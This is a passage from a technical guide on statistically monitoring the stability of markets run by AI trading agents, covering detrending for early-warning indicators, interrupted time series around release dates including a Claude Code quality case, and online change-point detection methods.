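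A market also has daily and weekly cycles, which add correlation. Subtracting the average for each hour of the week removes them, but estimating those averages takes several weeks of data, and they may change when the agents do. Leaving the cycles in may be tolerable. In the simulated epidemics of *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, the best statistics scored above 0.85 without seasonality (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and strong seasonality lowered the reported scores by 0.02 to 0.07.

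### Too narrow, too wide

A filter that follows the data too closely treats the slow fluctuations as part of the trend and subtracts them. Those are the fluctuations that reveal critical slowing down. For the imaginary market with hourly readings and a constant normal price, the Gaussian kernel has the following effect on φ (the bandwidth is the standard deviation of the bell curve):

| Return time | True φ | φ after a 200-hour filter | φ after a 10-hour filter |
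|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 50 hours | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

With the 10-hour filter, when a market slows down 25-fold, its estimated return time rises only from 1.5 to 4.3 hours. The distortion is greatest near the tipping point, because the fluctuations get slower while the filter's bandwidth stays the same.

The wide filter is far more accurate here only because the normal price never moves. If the normal price drifts within the bandwidth, part of the drift stays in the data and raises the autocorrelation. A Gaussian kernel with a 200-hour bandwidth gives nearly all its weight to about 800 hours of data, or 33 days, and in the turnover example the model would change about four times in that period.

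Software packages can define bandwidth differently. In R's ksmooth function, the standard deviation of the Gaussian weights is 0.37 times the stated bandwidth, so copying a bandwidth from a study that used a different definition can produce a much narrower filter than intended.

### A smooth filter around an abrupt step

Model updates can shift the normal price in a single step, which no smooth curve can match. A Gaussian kernel turns the step into a ramp that starts before the step and ends after it. Subtracting the ramp leaves an error of minus half the step's height just before the update and plus half just after, and the error fades over about two bandwidths on either side. A filter that uses only past data is correct up to the step, then wrong by almost the full height just after it, and some error remains until the old data have left the filter's window.

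In the earlier example, a step of two standard deviations in the middle of a 200-hour window raised φ from 0.61 to 0.80. Linear detrending lowers it to 0.68. Detrending with a Gaussian kernel with a 20-hour bandwidth gives 0.59, which is close to the original 0.61 only because two errors nearly cancel. The filter alone would have lowered φ to 0.56, and what remains of the step raises it to 0.59. The errors would not cancel with another step size or return time.

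The error is recognisable in the indicator series, which rises when the step enters the window, stays high while the step is inside, and falls when it leaves. Detrending also removes only changes in the mean. If the update changed λ or σ as well, the window still mixes data from two markets, and the only clean solution is to cut the data at the step.

### What happens when the settings vary

Analysts commonly use a window half the length of the series and detrend with a Gaussian filter whose bandwidth is 10% of that length. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) used both settings on a simulated harvested resource with 970 observations before its collapse. They then varied the window from 25% to 75% of the series and the bandwidth from 5 to 200 points. Autocorrelation rose under every combination. The standard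 deviation usually rose too, but it fell with some small bandwidths, probably because the filter had removed most of the variability. The simulation was close to an ideal case, with one slow driver and no other changes.

Results on other records are much less uniform. Lenton and colleagues ran similar sweeps on three records of past climate and three climate models, and measured the trend in autocorrelation with Kendall's τ:

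| Data before the transition | Observations | Mean τ ± standard deviation over the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ice core (Vostok) | 513 | 0.00 ± 0.32 |
| Greenland ice core (GISP2) | 132 | 0.04 ± 0.18 |
| Caribbean sediment (Cariaco) | 2,111 | 0.42 ± 0.22 |
| CLIMBER-2 model | 783 | 0.64 ± 0.24 |
| GENIE-2 model | 5,270 | 0.58 ± 0.21 |
| GENIE-1 model | 37,600 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |

Only GENIE-1, a model with simple noise and a driver that changed steadily for some 38,000 years, gave a trend that hardly depended on the settings. In the Antarctic record, bandwidths up to 70 observations gave rising autocorrelation and longer ones gave falling autocorrelation. The researchers could justify ruling out the longer bandwidths because these visibly failed to follow the trend in the data. In the Greenland record, the direction of the autocorrelation trend also depended on both settings, and 132 observations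 are probably too few to tell which direction is right.

In GENIE-2, where the collapse was certain, the annual data showed a rise only with bandwidths above about 10% of the series length. The customary 10% is right at that threshold, so it could miss the rise. *Probabilistic multivariate early warning signals* (2022) used the two common settings as its defaults and found that only a small set of combinations identified the signal correctly.

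The conventions make little sense for a live monitor anyway, because they come from studies of finished records that end at a known transition. After a year of monitoring, a window of half the series would span six months, which in the turnover example include about 21 model changes. Both settings would also keep growing as the record gets longer, for no reason related to the market.

A sweep can also mislead if the analyst uses it to choose the settings that give the strongest result. *Detecting Early-warning signals in Time Series of Visits to Points of Interests* (2020) tried 31 window lengths with many bandwidths, and dated the public's response to COVID-19 using the combination with the highest τ. Some combination will give a high τ by chance even in a stable system, and this rule will select it. *Measuring Health System Resilience During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* used a better method.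 It fixed its window in advance at 27% of the sick-leave data, the 13 months before the pandemic, and only then compared it with windows from 15% to 50% and a range of bandwidths.

### A procedure

1. Estimate the return time from a period when the market was healthy, and decide on the smallest loss of recovery that would justify action. The formula for T then gives the shortest usable window. Take several readings per return time.
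2. Find the average time between changes that matter, leaving out updates that affect too few agents to move λ noticeably.
3. Choose a bandwidth of at least four times the longest return time the monitor has to recognise. (Even then it will read 50 hours as about 38.) Check that the normal price has no steps or fast drift within the span of the filter.
4. Write down the window, bandwidth, detrending method and alarm rule before computing any indicator on the data in question.
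5. Vary the window and the bandwidth separately around these values, as *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* does with one backward window for the mean and another for the indicators. Report the result for every combination, including those in which the trend reverses. Agreement across the sweep is not independent confirmation, because all the combinations use the same data, and overlapping windows make a trend look more significant than it is.
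6. If the shortest usable window is longer than the time between changes, stop. In the worked example the market needs at least 10.8 days and gets 8.5. The monitor should then report that it has no estimate, because users would take a flat line on a dashboard as a sign of stability.

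## Using known deployment dates as breakpoints

A monitor that has to split its data wherever the normal price changes abruptly can take the dates from the market operator's release log, if the operator keeps one. Interrupted time series analysis is the standard method for data with a dated event in the middle. Most of its users work in public health and use it to evaluate vaccination programmes or hospital policies that nobody could assign at random.

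### Segmented regression

The usual model fits one straight line before the event and another after it. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, write it as

y = β0 + β1t + β2D + β3(t − T)D + error

Here T is the time of the release, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

- β0, the level at the start of the series
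- β1, the trend before the release
- β2, the jump at the release
- β3, the change in the trend after it

Without the release, D would have stayed at 0 and the expected path would have been β0 + β1t. The estimated effect at time t is the difference from that path, β2 + β3(t − T).

Suppose the normal price starts at 100 and rises by 0.05 a day, and a release on day 30 lowers it by 2 but adds 0.1 a day to the trend. On day 40 the normal price is 101, while the old trend would have given 102, so the effect of the release is −1. The effect reaches zero on day 50 and averages zero over the first 40 days after the release, so estimating only the average effect over that period would miss both the drop and the steeper trend.

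The estimate depends on the old trend being a good guide to what would have happened without the release. Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026), in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*, set out two assumptions. First, the release must not affect earlier data, as it would if agents traded differently in anticipation. Second, nothing else may change the series at the release, apart from influences that the statistical model includes and the release doesn't affect. Trading volume would be a poor choice to include, because a new agent model may well change it. A partial check is to pretend that the release happened earlier and estimate the effect between the false date and the true one. If there is a clear effect in that period, something had already changed before the release.

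If the monitor tracks a proportion, such as the share of orders that fail, a linear model can produce impossible values. Linden (2026) reproduced a linear analysis of a Kenyan hospital policy in *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis* and got confidence intervals that went below 0% or above 100% in 35 of 66 weeks. Modelling the log-odds of the proportion avoids this.

### Testing for a change in stability

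Segmented regression describes the normal price, but the early warning indicators depend on how the price fluctuates around it. Most versions assume a single autocorrelation and a single variance for the whole series. Cruz, Bender and Ombao (2017), in *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data*, let both change. They fit the regression, take the residuals r (observed minus fitted values) and model each side separately:

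rₜ = φ₁rₜ₋₁ + eₜ before the release, where the shocks e have variance s₁²

rₜ = φ₂rₜ₋₁ + eₜ after the release, where the shocks e have variance s₂²

The regression has already removed the step, so it no longer inflates φ. Cruz, Pinto-Orellana and colleagues offer free software for this model in *RITS* (2021). They treat a higher φ as an improvement because it makes patients' ratings of a hospital more predictable, but in a market a higher φ means slower recovery.

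**The test for φ** divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (φ₂ − φ₁) / √((1 − φ₁²)/n₁ + (1 − φ₂²)/n₂)

A z value beyond ±2 is significant at roughly the 5% level. Cruz and colleagues use an F-test that compares the fit of one shared φ with the fit of two, but it assumes the noise variance stayed the same. With only about 200 hourly readings on each side of a change, as in the example of 50 independent endpoints, the return time has to rise from 2 hours to about 3.5 hours before z reaches 2.

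**The test for noise** uses the ratio s₂²/s₁². Cruz and colleagues compare variances only if the residuals have no autocorrelation, because dependent data invalidate the usual F-test. But the shocks e are independent if the autoregressive model holds, so the test can use them instead. With 200 readings on each side, a ratio above about 1.32 or below 0.76 is significant. (Extreme shocks, which are common in markets, make this test raise too many alarms, and resampling the shocks gives a safer threshold.)

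The ratio can mislead because s² depends on the recovery rate λ as well as the noise strength σ. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour and σ stays the same, s² rises by 43% in hourly data, so the test will probably indicate stronger noise. One remedy is to calculate σ² = 2λs²/(1 − φ²) on each side of the breakpoint and compare the results. Another is to take readings every ten minutes, which reduces the rise in s² to 7%.

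Short records give very little information about φ. Cruz and colleagues had 60 monthly satisfaction scores from each of four hospital units. The estimated changes in φ ran from −0.30 to 0.27, but every 95% confidence interval was wider than 1. The variance test did find that the variance in one unit had halved.

If the tests find no change at a release, the monitor can fit a separate level to each version but estimate a single φ from both. This lengthens the window and keeps the step in level out of the estimate. However, the shared estimate can hide several losses of stability that are each too small to detect. Running both tests at the 5% level after each of 43 changes a year would also produce about four false alarms, so it makes sense to test only releases that reach a large share of the agents, or to use a stricter threshold.

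### Autocorrelated errors and short segments

Autocorrelation also makes the estimates of β2 and β3 look more precise than they are, because neighbouring readings partly repeat each other. Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) show this in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, using 155 months of hospital admissions for childhood pneumonia in Kenya. A new vaccine appeared to reduce admissions by about 27%. Ordinary regression gave a 95% interval of 12% to 40% for the reduction, but the Prais-Winsten method gave −2% to 47%, which includes zero.

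The Prais-Winsten method has three steps:

1. Fit the regression and estimate φ from its residuals.
2. Subtract φ times the previous value from every observation and every predictor. The first observation has no predecessor, so multiply it by √(1 − φ²) instead.
3. Fit the regression again to the transformed data, whose errors are now roughly independent.

In simulated series of 20 to 300 points, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary regression. The standard version uses one φ for the whole series, so if φ changed at the release, step 2 needs separate values for before and after it.

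Turner and colleagues simulated series of 6 to 100 points. They recommend ordinary regression for series with fewer than 12 points and restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for the parameters used to estimate the trend, for longer ones. They found that the Durbin-Watson test, a common check for autocorrelation, is nearly useless on short series. With 48 points and a true φ of 0.2, it detected the autocorrelation only 7% of the time, so it is safer to adjust for autocorrelation whatever the test shows. They simulated φ only up to 0.8, and a market near a tipping point would have a higher value.

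All the methods underestimated φ in short series, and an expanding window has the same bias while it is still short. Fitting a straight line increases the bias to about −(2 + 4φ)/n, where n is the number of observations. With a true φ of 0.7, the average estimate from the first 50 hours of a new version would be 0.60, so each release would seem to speed up recovery at first. The monitor should correct for the bias or compare estimates from stretches of equal length.

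### Staged rollouts

Providers often move traffic to a new version in stages. The share w of activity on the new version, which might go from 0.05 to 0.25 to 1, should then replace D. In a market, w should be the share of trading volume rather than accounts.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects*, applied a similar model to free delivery care in Ethiopia, replacing the step with a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve fitted the 108 months of data better than an immediate change did, but the estimated long-term effect depended on how long they assumed the transition took. A log of traffic shares records the transition directly, so its length does not have to be assumed.

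For stability, the natural assumption is that the recovery rate is a weighted average:

λ = (1 − w)λ_old + wλ_new

If the agents' buying and selling simply add up, the recovery rate λ is the average of the old and new versions' rates, weighted by volume. With an old rate of 0.5 and a new rate of 0.1, λ is still 0.48 when the new version has 5% of the volume. A trial at that share could reveal broken orders, but not, realistically, a fivefold drop in the new version's recovery rate.

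The average is wrong if agents on the new version react strongly to one another, because the effect grows faster than their share. It is safer to treat the rollout as a separate period with its own level and trend, as *The use of segmented regression for evaluation of an interrupted time series* does for a health programme, and compare only the periods before and after it. This leaves less data for the comparison, and a slow rollout may last until the next release.

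### Delayed effects

A release may take time to affect the market, for example if agents first have to build up memories under the new version. It can also affect the market before its official date if some users have early access. In three of the four hospital units that Cruz and colleagues studied, the estimated change came two to six months before the official start, possibly because trainees were already using the new methods.

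Their remedy is to try every date in a range around the official one and keep the date that fits best. The range should be narrow, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the data. Trying many dates makes a chance finding more likely, so the significance threshold must be stricter. The RITS software makes this correction for changes in level and trend, but for φ the analyst would have to find the threshold by simulation.

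Analysts often leave analysis choices open. *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods* compared 44 study protocols with the published results and found that many researchers had not specified which effects they would measure. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) notes that the method needs a substantive reason for its breakpoint, such as a deployment. Without such a reason, the method only tests whether the series changed.

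### Several releases close together

Each further release adds its own step and change of trend to the regression, and leaving one out distorts the estimates of the others. Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, simulated a second step half the size of the first. When they left the second step out of the model, the estimates of both the first step and the change of trend were biased.

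Adding terms works only if there is enough data between releases. Estimating a trend takes at least two points between each release and the next, and estimating φ takes hundreds. In real test scores from Dutch pupils, with eight test dates and two school closures, adding a term for the second closure and another for a curved trend moved one estimate of the change in learning rate from −7 to +39.

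If the shape of an earlier release's effect is unknown, the analyst can average over several possible shapes. Stockton and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of a Texas abortion law on recorded pregnancies, but the pandemic had already disturbed the series. They fitted 14 versions of the pandemic's effect, including a permanent step and a fading pulse, and gave more weight to those that best predicted the data from before the law.

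When two releases are a few days apart, the practical approach is to treat them as one event and report their joint effect. Analysts can use the log to separate the effects if the releases reached different agents or had different rollout schedules. If both reached the same agents at the same time, no statistical method can separate their effects, and someone has to test the two changes separately outside the market.

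### Releases made in response to trouble

Suppose the price is three standard deviations below normal, φ is 0.9 per hour, and a provider rushes out a fix. Ten hours later the expected deviation is 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about one standard deviation, even if the fix did nothing. Similarly, if a high estimate of φ triggers the release, the next estimate will tend to be lower because part of the high value was probably chance.

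Linden notes that researchers regard protection against this regression to the mean as a main strength of interrupted time series. The protection comes from a long earlier record that shows what is normal, and it weakens when the last few readings determine the release date. The log should therefore record why each release happened. The analyst can then end the "before" period when the trouble began and check how quickly similar episodes passed without a fix. If every episode got a fix, a single series can show whether the market returned to its earlier stability, but determining whether the fix was the reason would take a control group.

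### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. On 26 March it released a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. The changes overlapped, so users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 went through five different periods:

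| Period | Changes in force | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Lower effort | 22 days |
| 26 March–7 April | Lower effort and deleted reasoning | 12 days |
| 7–10 April | Deleted reasoning | 3 days |
| 10–16 April | None | 6 days |
| 16–20 April | Length limit | 4 days |

Without these dates, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An analyst who knows the dates can give each change its own term, look for the deletion bug only in sessions that had been idle, and use 10–16 April as a comparison period. That would be enough to look for large changes in quality but not to estimate φ precisely, since four days of hourly readings give a φ of 0.7 a margin of error of about ±0.14.

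Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt on the same day it released a new model, Opus 4.7, so dates alone can't separate their effects for users who switched models that day. Anthropic separated them by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning its evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which ties the drop to the prompt rather than the new model.

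Outsiders had noticed a change. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching code first to editing it first. But the full timeline came out only on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change, which is too late for a live monitor to use. None of the three changes altered the model, and the API was unaffected, so the endpoint tests described earlier would not have detected any of them.

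### What the event log must record

A log of model names would also have missed all three changes. The people who run the agents know their prompts and tools, while the provider knows about routing and changes to the serving system, so a market operator has to collect entries from both. Each entry needs:

- **Version:** the exact model version, not only the model's name, and the version of the software around it.
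- **System prompt:** the full text, because a single line can change behaviour.
- **Tools and settings:** the tools available to the agent, its reasoning effort and how it stores or deletes its history.
- **Routing share:** the share of activity on each version at each stage of the rollout, and which agents received it.
- **Time:** when the change took effect, in one time zone and at least as precisely as the monitor's readings. The date of the announcement is not a substitute.
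- **Reason:** whether the release was planned or a response to trouble, and what triggered it.
- **Rollback:** a separate entry with its own time and the version it restored. If the release caused a change in λ, the rollback should reverse it, which gives the monitor a second test. The reversal may be incomplete in a market where some agents have already gone bankrupt.

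## Finding unannounced breakpoints with online change detection

Even a careful event log misses some breakpoints, because providers make unannounced updates and agents can change their strategies without a new release. A monitor has to find these breakpoints, also called change points, in the data. A live monitor needs an online method to raise the alarm, because online methods check after every new observation whether the process has changed, while offline methods search a finished record.

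### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative. The user has to specify the probability density of the observations before the change (p₀) and after it (p₁). *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the standard form:

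1. Start with S₀ = 0.
2. For each new observation xₙ, calculate zₙ = ln(p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)). This is positive if the observation fits the changed process better.
3. Update the sum: Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ).
4. Raise an alarm when Sₙ reaches a threshold h. The best estimate of when the change happened is the last time the sum was zero.

For a shift in the mean from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 1, z is x − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3.

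To look for slower recovery, the test has to judge each reading given the one before it. In the first-order autoregressive model, where the shocks e have variance s², a change from φ₀ to φ₁ gives

zₙ = [(xₙ − φ₀xₙ₋₁)² − (xₙ − φ₁xₙ₋₁)²] / (2s²)

### Delay against false alarms

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. If h = ln(γ), the average time between false alarms is at least γ observations, according to *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023). After a change, the sum grows by an average of D per observation, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much information each observation gives about the change. The delay is therefore about

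ln(γ) / D

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no online detector can do better than this in the worst case when γ is large. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Tze Leung Lai extended the bound to dependent data in 1998. A monitor of φ needs this extension. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that a detector has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it stops, and that each observation supplies D of them.

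For independent data, a shift in the mean of δ standard deviations gives D = δ²/2. For a change in φ with s² constant, D = (φ₁ − φ₀)²/(2(1 − φ₁²)). With γ = 10,000, ln(γ) is 9.21 and the delays are:

| Change | D per observation | Delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 2 standard deviations, independent data | 2 | 5 |
| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation, independent data | 0.5 | 18 |
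| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation, φ = 0.7 | 0.088 | 104 |
| φ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 235 |
| φ rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.014 | 663 |

With hourly readings, γ = 10,000 means about one false alarm every 14 months. The monitor then takes almost ten days to detect a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.7, which roughly doubles the return time. In the example of 50 independent endpoints, there is about a 68% chance that another model changes before the monitor detects this one. If the next change reverses the first, the sum drifts back to zero and the monitor may never detect either.

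Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of γ. Allowing ten times as many reduces the delay from 235 hours to 176. Limiting the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period doesn't avoid the trade-off either. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that the minimum delay then grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

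There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, if λ falls while the noise strength σ stays the same, s² rises too, and a test that uses both φ and s² needs only about 126 hours to detect the same change in φ. Stronger shocks alone could also trigger this test. It detects a fivefold drop in λ, from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour, in little more than a day. Second, changes that affect many agents are rarer if endpoints change together. With five independent groups, the average gap between changes is 85 days, which leaves plenty of time for detection.

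### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM works best if the user guesses p₁ correctly, which is unlikely for a silent update. The generalised likelihood-ratio test avoids the guess by trying every possible change time and size and keeping the best-fitting combination. A naive implementation takes more computation with every new observation.

FOCuS, a 2023 algorithm, gets exactly the same answer much faster. For each candidate change time, the test statistic is a quadratic curve in the size of the change. Many of these curves lie below the others everywhere and can't become the best whatever data arrive later, so the algorithm deletes them. The number of remaining curves grows only logarithmically with the length of the record.

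*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides the algorithm in R and Python. In its introductory example, the mean shifts by one standard deviation after 100 observations. The alarm comes 41 observations later, when the algorithm is keeping only 12 candidate times for the change. An ideal CUSUM, which knows both means in advance, would take about 18 observations, but the example is a single run, so luck also affects the result. The package also has a non-parametric version, which tracks the share of observations below several fixed levels and so doesn't assume Gaussian data.

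Kernel methods compare whole distributions and need even fewer assumptions, but they can miss small changes. In simulations for *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026), most methods detected moderate and large shifts in the mean within about 10 observations. One of them, MMDEW, often failed to detect small shifts within 1,000 observations.

Most of these detectors look for a change in the distribution of single readings, which can stay the same while the dynamics change. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems, each with two variables. In one, each variable returns straight to its normal value, while in the other the pair spirals back, yet the variances and correlation are the same in both systems. CHASM therefore repeatedly estimates the matrix that links each set of readings to the next and tracks its largest eigenvalues. With a single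 variable, the only eigenvalue is φ. This makes CHASM better suited to monitoring stability than a test for shifts in the mean, although it also needs enough data to estimate φ.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible run length r, the number of observations since the last change. The user supplies a hazard rate H, which is the probability of a change at each step. If some model changes every 8.5 days, H is 1/204 per hour, or about 0.005. For each new observation, the algorithm does the following:

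1. For each possible r, use the last r observations to calculate the probability density πᵣ of the new one.
2. Multiply the probability of r by πᵣ(1 − H). This is the weight for the run continuing, so r becomes r + 1.
3. Multiply the probability of each r by πᵣH and add up the results. This is the weight for a new run starting, with r = 0.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.
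5. Update the parameter estimates for each run length.

For example, the algorithm may give a probability of 95% to a run of 50 observations and 5% to a run of 2. The next observation has a density of 0.02 under the long run and 0.30 under the short one. The weights are then 0.0189 for the long run, 0.0149 for the short run and 0.0002 for a new run. After this one surprising observation, the probabilities are about 56%, 44% and 0.5%, so a recent change is almost as likely as no recent change.

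With a constant hazard rate H, the probability that the run length r is 0 equals H whatever the data. An alarm should therefore depend on the total probability of short runs, such as all those under 24 hours.

The output is useful for a monitor because it gives a probability for each possible start of the current segment, and an indicator can be averaged over those starts with the probabilities as weights. Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, allowing the variance to change from segment to segment. They assume independent data within each segment, but a user can replace the formula for πᵣ with an autoregressive one that predicts each reading from the reading before it.

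The computation per step grows with the length of the record unless the algorithm discards very unlikely run lengths. In *Bagel*, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) instead merge neighbouring change times that imply similar parameters, which keeps the computation per step constant. Their method also covers changes in slope and seasonal patterns, and they applied it to records of language-model requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud. However, it assumes independent noise around the trend.

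Some breaks reverse quickly, as when a provider rolls back a faulty release. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (Chen and Wu, 2025) extends the method to separate such temporary anomalies from lasting changes. It also shows why a monitor shouldn't average its data before searching for breaks. Averaging over blocks of 5 or 10 readings smoothed out a short anomaly and made an abrupt change look gradual.

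### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN so that users would not have to choose a window length. The window grows while the data look steady and shrinks when they change:

1. Add the new observation to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compare the two means.
3. If the means differ by more than a limit ε for any split, drop the oldest data and return to step 2.

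For observations between 0 and 1, the limit is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. If the monitor tracks the share of failed orders, with 200 observations in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.23, so the share would have to change by 23 percentage points. A version that takes the variance into account is less strict, but the basic formula shows how much data a guarantee without strong assumptions can require.

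ADWIN compares means, so it won't react to slower recovery alone. A monitor could instead feed it the product of each deviation and the previous one, whose average is φV. But these products are correlated with one another and have no fixed upper limit, which breaks the assumptions behind ε.

### Did the inputs change, or the responses?

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of data. Virtual drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X, while real drift is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of the response Y to a given input. For a trading agent, X includes prices, news and the agent's holdings, and Y is its order. A week of bad news is virtual drift, and it makes agents sell more even if each would still respond to the same news as before. A model update can cause real drift by changing how agents respond to the same news.

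The difference affects which data to keep. If only the inputs changed, earlier estimates of how agents respond may still hold, although more dramatic news can raise σ and therefore the variance. If the responses changed, the earlier data no longer describe the current market.

Standard detectors can't tell the two apart. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes training two classifiers to guess whether an observation comes from an older or a recent window. The first sees only the inputs, and the second also sees the responses. If the first guesses well, the inputs have changed, and if the second does clearly better than the first, so have the responses. Oda compared this method with others on simulated streams, in which either the inputs or the correct responses changed, or nothing did:

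| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of small rule changes | 56–5,320 |
| Page-Hinkley (a form of CUSUM) | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| DDM (tracks the error rate) | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| D3 (sees only inputs) | 0% | All changes in responses | 1,000 |
| Two classifiers | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The perfect scores come from only 40 runs, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 9%. The method is also slow. Another method, WATCH, detected large rule changes within 34 to 51 observations but missed three of five small ones.

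In an agent market, some agents' orders move the prices that others see, so a change in responses soon changes the inputs as well, and the monitor will usually detect both. During a crash, agents may see prices unlike any in the older window, which leaves no earlier responses to compare with theirs. Oda's method reports such cases as "incomparable" and doesn't treat them as evidence that the responses stayed the same.

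### Autocorrelation produces false breaks

Most change detectors assume independent observations. In an autocorrelated series, the price can stay above its average for many hours by chance, which looks like a shift in the mean. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) estimates that ignoring autocorrelation inflates the variance of the test statistic by a factor of one plus twice the sum of all the autocorrelations. In the first-order autoregressive model, this factor is

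(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

It is 3 for φ = 0.5, 19 for φ = 0.9 and 99 for φ = 0.98. So a threshold that works in a healthy market produces more and more false breaks as the market approaches a tipping point. If the monitor discards its old data after every break, it keeps shortening its record while φ is rising, and may never have enough data to detect the rise.

A simple remedy is to multiply the threshold of the likelihood-ratio test by this factor. A better one is to include the autocorrelation in the test, as Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) do in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*. Their version of FOCuS first subtracts the part of each reading that earlier readings predict. It also accounts for the first few readings after a change, whose predictions still use data from before the change.

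Fan and colleagues tested it on three records of about 800,000 measurements each from a telecommunications network. They set the thresholds to give a 1% chance of a false alarm over a million observations. At that setting, the ordinary version needed a much higher threshold and found 813 to 1,340 changes per record, while the new version found 2,697 to 4,030. For changes that both found, the average delay was 6 to 42 observations with the ordinary version and 1 to 6 with the new one. Nobody knows how many of the extra changes were real, because the records have no verified change points.

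One limitation for an agent market is that the method assumes φ stays constant and the price jumps to its new level at once. If agents instead push the price gradually towards a new normal level, the readings just after the change will differ from what the method expects, and subtracting the predictions before running ordinary FOCuS may work better.

Second, the method needs steady training data to estimate φ. With a short training period and strong autocorrelation, it did worse than the version that ignores autocorrelation. Fan and colleagues used 1,000 observations for the network data. Collecting that many hourly readings takes six weeks, and in the turnover example about five models would change in that time.

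A threshold should also allow for errors in the estimated φ. Fan and colleagues do this by simulation:

1. Fit an autoregressive model to the training data.
2. Simulate many series without a change, each as long as the training and monitoring periods together.
3. In each series, re-estimate the model from the training part, run the detector on the rest and record the highest value of the test statistic.
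4. For a 5% false alarm rate, choose the threshold that 5% of these maximums exceed.

The Python package *gridcp* (2026) can similarly calibrate its detectors to either a false alarm probability or an average time between false alarms. Extreme shocks also cause false breaks, mostly near the beginning and end of a record. *Detecting A Single Change-point* recommends a minimum segment length to reduce them.

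### How accurate is segmentation?

*TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 26 algorithms on 592 series with labelled change points, including recordings of human movement and industrial machines. Its main score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the detected segments overlap the true ones.

The best method, ClaSP, averaged 0.70. It compares the shapes of short stretches of data and did best on single-variable series with few breaks. PELT, which finds the segmentation with the best fit after a fixed penalty for each break, scored 0.69. When methods were given the true number of breaks, the best one scored 0.78, so part of the error comes from not knowing how many breaks there are.

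No method was best everywhere, and settings mattered more than the choice between the leading methods. For PELT and several others, scores under the best and worst settings differed by 0.35 to 0.50. With poor settings, these methods could do worse than one that always places a single break. The top scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the correct answers.

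Accuracy is likely to be lower when monitoring a market. The benchmark treats every change as abrupt and gives each algorithm the whole series, whereas an online detector has only the data observed so far. A person switching from walking to running also produces a far more obvious change than a market whose φ rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

### A gradual decline cut into steps

Segmentation can hide a gradual approach to a tipping point. If φ rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9 over 3,000 hours, a detector that assumes constant segments will approximate the rise with a series of steps. With three segments of 1,000 hours, the average φ is 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Within each segment, the averages of the two halves differ by only 0.05, or 1 to 1.5 standard errors. A trend test that restarts after every break would therefore probably miss the rise, even though the first and last segments differ by almost seven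 standard errors.

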